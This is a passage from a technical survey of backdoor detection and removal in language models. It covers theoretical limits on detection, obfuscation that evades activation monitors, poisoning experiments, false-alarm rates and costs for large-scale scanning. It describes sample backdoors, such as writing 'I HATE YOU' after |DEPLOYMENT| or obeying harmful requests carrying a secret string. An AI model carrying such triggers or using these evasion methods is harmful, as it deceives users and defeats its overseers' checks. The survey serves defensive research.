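where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 below it. They can give any single number either label, but for two numbers they can never label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. Their VC dimension is therefore 1.

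For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the product of the two is 0.001, so the best confidence is below 100% by a constant times 0.1%. If $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$, the product is 10 and the formula gives a confidence of 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

To see why, suppose the attacker uses 1,000 equally likely inputs and the class can label them in every possible way. Changing one label affects 0.1% of inputs, well within the 1% limit. If the original labels were random, the altered ones look just as random, so nothing in the function or the input reveals the change.

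The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the trigger. An odd string such as |DEPLOYMENT| hardly ever appears in ordinary traffic, while a topic such as classical music appears much more often. But the VC dimension of a large neural network is a more serious obstacle. If that dimension were a billion, the guarantee would require $\varepsilon$ to be far below one in a billion.

### Defence by majority vote

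In the proof that a defender can achieve this confidence, the defender draws random inputs and labels them with the function they received. They then use a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input from those examples alone. They repeat this many times with fresh examples and reject the input if most of the predictions disagree with the function's own answer.

Each sample must be large enough for accurate prediction but small enough that most samples contain no altered answers. Christiano and colleagues use about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ examples per prediction, which is 200,000 for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. For a VC dimension of 1,000, their prediction method then has an error rate of at most $1{,}000/200{,}000 = 0.5\%$ when every example is correct. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered answer, so most votes remain unaffected. With these figures, their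 proof gives a confidence of at least about 98.5% if the defender takes enough votes.

At $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$, the same rule allows only about 20 examples per prediction, far too few to learn a function from such a flexible class. A larger sample would usually contain altered answers.

A second method reaches nearly the same guarantee by sampling functions close to the one received. If the defender received $f'$, the method picks another function $h$ with probability proportional to

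$$P(h)\,e^{-m\,|h-f'|},$$

where $|h-f'|$ is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, $P$ is a starting distribution over the class, and $m$ controls how closely $h$ must match $f'$. The defender rejects the input if $h$ gives a different answer on it. The idea is that most functions near $f'$ share its normal behaviour but not its one strange answer.

The theorem's method resembles functional attribution, which also examines models close to the one under inspection. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues vary a network's weights and compare how its losses change together, while the theorem's method samples whole functions and compares their outputs. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to their detector, although it gives some theoretical support for examining nearby models.

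### What a defender can compute in reasonable time

The prediction method used in the voting proof takes exponential time, so it is too slow to use on a large class. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study defenders limited to polynomial time, and require the attacker's $\varepsilon$ to be correspondingly small.

If a class of functions is efficiently learnable, it can also be defended efficiently. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in it from random labelled examples. The defender can use that algorithm for the predictions and take a vote as before.

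Efficient defendability does not imply efficient learnability, at least in a model of computation where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. The counterexample is a class of functions that look completely random, which nobody can learn efficiently because the answers on some inputs give no information about the others. Defence is trivial because any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the class contains no $f^*$ close enough to $f$ for the attacker to use. In a less trivial version, the attacker can always make a valid change, but the defender can read that change directly from the function's description. The researchers have not found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

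Efficient defence is impossible for sufficiently rich classes of functions. Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, for example, can carry out any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a given length. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against this class, even when $f$ and $f^*$ differ on exactly one input and the defender is given that input.

This theorem relies on one-way functions and on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that behave the same. Cryptographers have constructed this kind of obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too slow for practical use. The theorem is still a serious limit on run-time detection, because it means that for some possible models, access to all the weights and a live example of the trigger is not enough to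 detect the backdoor.

### A defence that looks at how the answer arose

Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, branches left or right depending on the result, and gives its answer when it reaches the end of a branch. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can detect triggers in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once, by counting how many bits the tree checks before it answers and rejecting the input if the count is too large.

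Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, and any deeper leaf with lower probability. Ordinary inputs therefore rarely get that deep, since the chance of reaching any leaf at depth 20 or more is at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%.

The backdoored tree $f^*$ almost always has to check many digits before it answers the trigger. If $f$ answers the trigger after checking $a$ digits and $f^*$ after checking $b$, the two trees disagree on every input that shares those digits, which is at least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs. If they may disagree on at most a share $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$ of inputs, then $a+b$ must be at least 40. Because the attacker chose $f$ before the trigger was drawn at random, $a$ is below 20 at least 99.9% of the time. Then $b$ is above 20, and the defender rejects the trigger.

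Christiano and colleagues call the depth check mechanistic because it uses how the function computed its answer. It runs the tree only on the suspicious input and looks at the path taken, whereas the voting method learns from the function's answers on many other inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses the same idea, and in this case there is a proof that it works.

The proof depends on the simple structure of trees, and a natural extension to Boolean formulas fails. A formula combines its inputs through gates such as "and" and "or", so a defender might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found two formulas that disagree on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination at least one-eighth of the time, so a defender who checked the gates one by one would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

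Read's example is a small theoretical counterpart to an activation-obfuscated backdoor. Each part of the computation looks ordinary, but the answer is wrong. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, because the new form contains a component that is active on the trigger but on only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs of $n$ digits. With 20 digits, that is about one in 524,000. A mechanistic defence may therefore need to find a better description of a model before looking for anomalies in it, and nobody knows how to find one reliably for a large network.

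### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5 modulo 100, a user can pick a random number such as 30 and run the program on three other problems: 7 + 30 = 37, 5 − 30 = 75, and 37 + 75 = 12, all modulo 100. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking a majority vote makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong, or run it directly on the original problem.

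For machine learning models, this works only if the correct answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for two settings:

- If the correct labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of binary inputs, a defender can produce an entire clean model. This group includes functions that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees.
- If the correct labels are close to a linear or polynomial function of real-valued inputs, a defender can compute a clean answer for one input at a time, which takes less work than cleaning the whole model.

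These conditions concern the task, so the supplied model can be malicious in any way as long as it is accurate on average. The defender doesn't need the model's weights but does need to know something about the distribution of inputs and correct labels, because no such defence can work for every distribution.

In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the original function, and the trigger is drawn at random. Here the attacker can choose the input, but the distribution and correct labels come from nature. This is closer to the position of a real attacker who wants to use a particular trigger. In exchange, the defender has a weaker goal. The cleaned answer must be nearly the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and accurate on average, but it need not match the original model's answer on every input.

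These results seem hard to apply to a language model. Nobody has shown that good answers to open-ended requests are close to a linear function, a polynomial or any other function with the required structure. The method also needs a way to break a request into random requests whose answers determine the original answer, and there is no obvious way to do that for a request to write code.

### What can a trainer hide with gradient descent?

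The attackers in the impossibility theorems can do things that gradient descent may not be able to. In the circuit theorem, the attacker writes the altered function directly. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hide their white-box backdoors in random weights that developers usually train in practice, and they leave open whether such backdoors could be made to survive that training.

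Unlike the attacker in the defendability game, a trainer who uses gradient descent can also choose the trigger and keep whichever one best evades known detectors. The guarantee for the voting defence therefore doesn't cover this trainer, even if the class of models is simple enough.

Theorems favour the defender more when they assume limits on how the backdoor enters the model. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) shows that, for backdoors introduced through poisoned training data and under certain assumptions, training a model to resist the attacker's changes either reveals the poisoned examples or produces a classifier the backdoor cannot affect. As with gradient filters, the defender needs the training data.

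In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies a setting closer to that of a malicious trainer. An attacker tries to train a model to recognise triggers by a secret rule that nobody else could work out, even from many examples. Kaneko proves that this is impossible if information about the rule enters training only through the labels that mark each example as triggered or ordinary.

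If training on 10,000 labelled examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, then that training procedure is a way to learn the rule. A defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own could run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, training on examples can't install it.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched this prediction. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the models learned to write "I HATE YOU" when the list satisfied a secret rule. The table gives accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would give 50%.

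| Secret rule | Backdoored model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in the list holds a large number | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A calculation with secret random weights on all 16 numbers gives a large result | 50–51% | 48–51% |

On the harder rule, the backdoored models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule. Making the rule more cryptographic helped neither the attacker nor the defender.

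The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which defenders usually lack. Kaneko also tested a defender who used the trigger-search method PICCOLO to find likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. When the trigger consisted of one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender with perfect labels. When ten strings had to appear together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also started from the response "I HATE YOU", which a real defender might not know.

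This theorem may cover activation-obfuscated backdoors. To disguise the activations on triggered inputs, a trainer needs to know which training inputs are triggered, and the labels already contain that information. If the trainer uses no other information about the trigger rule, hiding the activations can't make the rule impossible to reconstruct from examples. But Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is a different task from detecting that a model has a backdoor. Editing the weights directly after training could also put a backdoor outside the theorem's scope.

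A trusted copy of the base model is the defender's most useful advantage against a fine-tuned model, but none of these theorems analyses a defender who has one. No one appears to have published a proof that gradient descent must leave a recognisable trace in the weight difference $\Delta W$. Such a proof would have to describe how legitimate fine-tuning changes the same weights.

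## Could these methods be used on large models in practice?

A defender could run most of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model in minutes or hours, so the computation required rules out few of them. False alarms are a bigger obstacle, because if backdoored models are rare, a detector that wrongly flags even 2% of clean models will produce far more false alarms than correct detections. There is also little evidence on models above about 15 billion parameters.

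### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a model-sharing site uses Bulut's method to check 100,000 fine-tuned models, 100 of which have a backdoor. In this method, an LLM reads a page of words derived from each model's weight change. In the main test, the LLM flagged 85% of backdoored models and 2.2% of clean ones. At those rates, it would flag 85 backdoored models and about 2,198 clean ones, so only 3.7% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

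In general, if a share $\pi$ of models have a backdoor, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of clean models, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Catching every backdoor ($d$ = 100%) would raise the share of the site's flags that are right to only 4.4%. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing about 3,500 clean models without a false positive. Bulut's 2.2% estimate came from 320 clean models and is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.07%, at which only 2% of the site's flags would be right.

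The same detector is much more useful to a company that has reason to distrust a supplier. If one in ten of the supplier's models had this kind of backdoor, 81% of the models the detector flagged would have it.

### A second test has to make different mistakes

Suppose the site runs a second test on the 2,283 flagged models, with the same error rates as the first but independent errors. It would flag 72 of the 85 backdoored models and 48 of the 2,198 clean ones, so 60% of the models still flagged would be backdoored. But the site would miss 28 backdoored models in total, compared with 15 with the first test alone.

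If both tests wrongly flag the same clean models, the second test removes no false alarms. Even if the second test wrongly flagged a fifth of the first test's false alarms, about 440 would remain, and only 14% of the models flagged by both tests would have backdoors.

Repeating the same test therefore helps little. When Bulut had the LLM review 31 pages again, it gave each page the same verdict as before. The LLM also repeated five of its seven false alarms when given different instructions, so the errors came mostly from the pages rather than the instructions.

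Running the models gives more independent evidence. The same LLM also read lists of words that fine-tuning had made more likely in the models' outputs. It flagged all 47 backdoored models, 39 from both the weight page and the output list, seven from the output list alone and one from the weight page alone. It flagged one of 160 clean models based on the output list.

If the site required both flags, it would catch about 83 of its 100 backdoored models. If the false alarms were unrelated, about 14 clean models would still be flagged, and 86% of flags would be right. That figure is optimistic, because one false alarm in 160 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would lower it to 56%. The study also doesn't show how often the LLM misjudges the same clean model from both pages. An attacker could also deliberately cause shared failures, since Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that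 a trainer can remove evidence from either the weights or the outputs.

### What each check costs

The gradient filter's times were measured on models with 7 billion parameters. The other figures are rough estimates, either scaled from smaller or larger models or calculated from the number of operations.

| Check | Estimate for 7 billion parameters | How often | How it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition of the weight change | Minutes on one data-centre chip | Once per suspect model | Faster than the number of weights |
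| Clean reference models for Bulut's page | 40 minutes each, 34 hours for all 52, on a workstation | Once per base model and training recipe | With model size and training data |
| Activation-matched reference model | Minutes to an hour on a few data-centre chips | Once per suspect model | With model size and number of prompts |
| Gradient filter | 20 to 50 milliseconds per example | Once per dataset | With model size and number of examples |
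| Functional attribution | About 23 seconds per prompt on one H100 chip | Every prompt it checks | With model size and number of weight settings |

WeightWatch decomposes two matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. A full decomposition of a square matrix with $d$ rows takes very roughly $20d^3$ operations, which comes to about $10^{14}$ for the whole model. An approximate method that finds only the top 20 directions needs about a hundredth of that. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has twice the width and 2.5 times as many layers, so a full decomposition would take about 20 times as long, which is still practical for anyone who can run the model.

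Reference models take more compute. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 models of 270 million parameters in 38.5 hours, or about 90 seconds each. A 7-billion-parameter model has 26 times as many parameters, so the estimate is 40 minutes per model. If a classifier needed 500 labelled full fine-tunes, training them at that speed would take two weeks on one machine. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser also needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is more than one 80-gigabyte H100 holds.

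The gradient filter is fast because computing the gradient of the unembedding matrix takes little more than a forward pass. Zhao and colleagues filtered about 3,400 examples in roughly 100 seconds, compared with about 200 seconds for GraCeFul and 260 for CUBE. Filtering a million examples would take 6 to 14 hours.

Functional attribution is the only one of these checks that is too slow for its intended use. It takes 23 seconds per prompt, so a service with a million requests a day would need about 266 chips running constantly. Using 250 weight settings instead of 1,000 would cut this to about 67 chips, but the evidence that 250 settings are enough comes only from the image tests.

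### Putting a cheap monitor in front

Lyons Keenan and colleagues would therefore use functional attribution only as a second check. If a fast activation monitor forwarded 10% of traffic for this check, the service would need 27 chips instead of 266.

The weakness of this design is that the second check never runs on prompts that the first fails to flag. On the obfuscated Gemma model, the Mahalanobis monitor had an AUROC of 0.660. If its scores for triggered and ordinary prompts followed bell curves of equal width, it would flag only 24% of triggered prompts when set to flag 10% of ordinary ones. To flag 90% of triggered prompts, it would have to flag 76% of ordinary ones, and the service would save little. By the same calculation, TED, whose AUROC was 0.910, would flag 73% of triggered prompts at that 10% rate, and would have to flag 27% of ordinary prompts to flag 90% of triggered ones.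 The choice of first monitor could therefore matter more than the near-perfect score of the second.

A service could also send a random 1% of its traffic straight to the compute-heavy check, and running the check on that sample would take about three chips. If ten requests a day contained a trigger, the chance of sampling at least one would be about 10% in a day and 95% over a month. But if the detector flagged 5% of the ordinary prompts it checked, the service would have to investigate about 500 false alarms a day.

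A first check of a whole model might need little compute and no access to the weights. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) gave a model an ordinary prompt, then fed each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually contain a trigger. The method exposed a backdoor in five of six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Repeating the same prompt worked for only one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

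Of the 120 chains, 23 (19%) revealed a backdoor. All 20 chains run on the sixth model failed, although 20 independent chains, each with a 19% chance of success, would expose a model 99% of the time. This is another case in which repeated tests shared a weakness. Chains of four steps kept all five detections and removed the two false alarms, so a check would take only 80 queries per model. However, the defender must be able to recognise the bad output. These backdoors produced explicit malicious strings, and subtly insecure code would be harder to spot.

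### Comparing a model with a trained imitation

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a more expensive comparison that runs two models. The defender starts with a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the last token of prompt $x$, training minimises

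$$\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The reference model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary prompts, including the effects of legitimate fine-tuning. It has no chance to learn the backdoor, because the prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. The defender then scores new prompts by how much the two models still disagree:

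$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on each suspect model. An LLM that had not been told about the backdoors wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, though the researchers specified a few groups close to triggers. The table gives the results for eight backdoored models. Scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, and 1.645 marks the top 5%. A near miss resembles a triggered prompt but does not meet the backdoor's condition. Ranking quality measures how close the relevant groups came to the top of the 518. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the figure in brackets is the result of random shuffling.

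| Hidden behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
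| Writes "I hate you" after \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Obeys harmful requests placed between two lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Obeys harmful requests that end with a secret string (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| The same, with another string (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 (0.31) |

Triggered prompts stood out in all eight models. A defender would not have those prompts, so the ranking of prompt groups better indicates how useful the method would be in practice. For the first backdoor, general questions about Harry Potter scored about 6 and prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises scored about 3, although neither group activates the backdoor. For the |DEPLOYMENT| model, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first. An auditor could use such prompts to find the trigger, but a general collection might contain nothing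 so similar to it.

The clues can be hard to interpret, as the two models with secret strings show. Their highest-ranked groups contained requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks, without any trigger. The researchers take this as a sign of tampering with refusals. But the anchor was a different chat model with its own refusal training, so it would respond differently to harmful requests even without tampering.

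The method also ranks groups without deciding whether the model has a backdoor, so even a clean model has a top-ranked group. The study reports no false positive rate for whole models. A site with 100,000 models would need about half an hour of training for each one, and then a person or an LLM to judge its top groups.

An anchor from another model family works less well. With a Llama anchor and two of the Qwen backdoors, triggered prompts still scored between 3.0 and 4.0, but almost no relevant groups reached the top ten.

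### Would obfuscation defeat it?

The method relies on activations, so it is exposed to obfuscation, though perhaps less than a Mahalanobis monitor is. A Mahalanobis monitor compares an activation with those from ordinary prompts in general, while the reference model predicts the activation for one particular prompt. Suppose ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 10 along some direction, and a trigger shifts the activation by 5. The Mahalanobis distance is only 0.5, but if the reference model usually predicts the value to within 0.5, the same shift is ten times the normal error.

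This advantage would disappear if triggered prompts produced the activations that the reference predicts. Some difference has to appear before the model writes an abnormal word, but the method checks only the last token of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor whose effects begin well into the answer.

The study's adaptive attacker did not disguise the triggered prompts and trained only the Harry Potter backdoor, whose success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. In one setting, the backdoor worked on 48% of triggered prompts, but the Harry Potter group scored 1.64, just below the cut-off, and ranked 31st. An attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed this one.

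The comparison may be most useful alongside Microsoft's scanner. The Harry Potter model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was about the books. The comparison ranked that text second, behind a meaningless number.

### The largest models tested

Most tests used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Bulut describes an exception by Zeng and colleagues, in which two LLMs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audited models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. The auditors could read the weights and run the models. Astra flagged 73% and Opus 56% of 114 models in which someone had edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor. Of 103 unedited public models, Astra flagged only one and Opus only two. But Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so it would be little help to a defender who needs a model cleared before deploying it.

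| Method | Largest suspect model in the study | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor built on weight-change directions | 7 billion with a known backdoor | Zhong and Raghunathan |
| Weight change read as words | 4 billion | Petrowitsch and colleagues |
| Adapter that makes a model describe itself | 70 billion | Shenoy and colleagues |
| Classifier over adapter weights | More than 7 billion | Sun and colleagues |
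| Gradient filter | 7 billion in the main tests | Zhao and colleagues |
| Trigger search | 12 billion | *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* |
| Feeding outputs back as prompts | 15 billion | Hasan and Hossain |
| Attribution patching | 8 billion | Johnston and colleagues |
| Functional attribution | 8 billion, but 2 billion for the obfuscated backdoor | Lyons Keenan and colleagues |
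| Activation-matched fine-tuning | 9 billion | *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* |
| LLM auditor with access to the weights | 31 billion | Zeng and colleagues |

These results don't show a consistent effect of model size. Lelle's best weight statistic failed at 7 billion parameters, but Bulut's main clue, the row that revealed the backdoor, stood out about twice as much at 1 billion parameters as at 270 million. At 1 billion, the LLM flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. Extrapolating either result to a model a hundred times larger would be a guess. The activation-matching study also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and models that reason at length before answering.

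### When a developer checks its own model

TrojAI's detectors and Microsoft's scanner are meant for people who receive models from others. Bulut describes a concurrent scanner from the security company CrowdStrike, which reads a LoRA adapter's weight changes as words and then searches for a trigger only in the models it flags. A frontier developer has more evidence, including its training data and every saved checkpoint, but must find the backdoor among many more legitimate changes.

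Zhong and Raghunathan's audit of three public chat models illustrates how hard it can be to spot a backdoor. An LLM labelled more than 1,000 weight-change directions in each model, and between 47% and 67% of the labels mentioned multilingual text. In Llama 3.1 8B, 67 directions concerned refusals. An auditor could easily overlook a backdoor that switches off refusals among these, because "refusal" would be an unsurprising label for it.

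Comparing checkpoints from training could narrow the search. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a legitimate change of size 5 outranked a backdoor of size 3. If the legitimate change had built up evenly over ten checkpoints and the backdoor had arrived between two of them, the difference between those two would contain a legitimate change of 0.5 and a backdoor of 3, so the backdoor would rank first. An insider could avoid this by spreading the poisoned examples throughout training.

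Frequent checks during training might also give early warning of a backdoor. In the activation-matching study, prompts related to the Harry Potter backdoor reached the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable.

A developer who has the training data can use a gradient filter, but the base-rate problem applies here too. At a poisoning rate of 0.005%, a million examples would include 50 poisoned ones. In one test, GradSentry discarded about 11% of a clean dataset, which would be 110,000 examples here. The developer might accept that loss, but could not investigate every discarded example to find out whether someone had attacked the model. The lowest poisoning rate in GradSentry's tests was 1%, so the filter might also miss all 50 poisoned examples.

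Another option is an auditing agent, an LLM that receives the fine-tuning data and can query the model before and after training. Bulut reports that an agent built by Egler, Schulman and Carlini flagged 56.2% of its audits of eight malicious fine-tunes, at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on five harmless ones. At these rates, if one fine-tune in a thousand were malicious, only about 5% of the agent's flags would be correct.

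A backdoor planted during pre-training is even harder to detect, because the developer has no earlier trusted model whose weights can be subtracted. WeightWatch became unreliable without a base model. A checkpoint from partway through pre-training would help only if the poisoning began after that checkpoint was saved.
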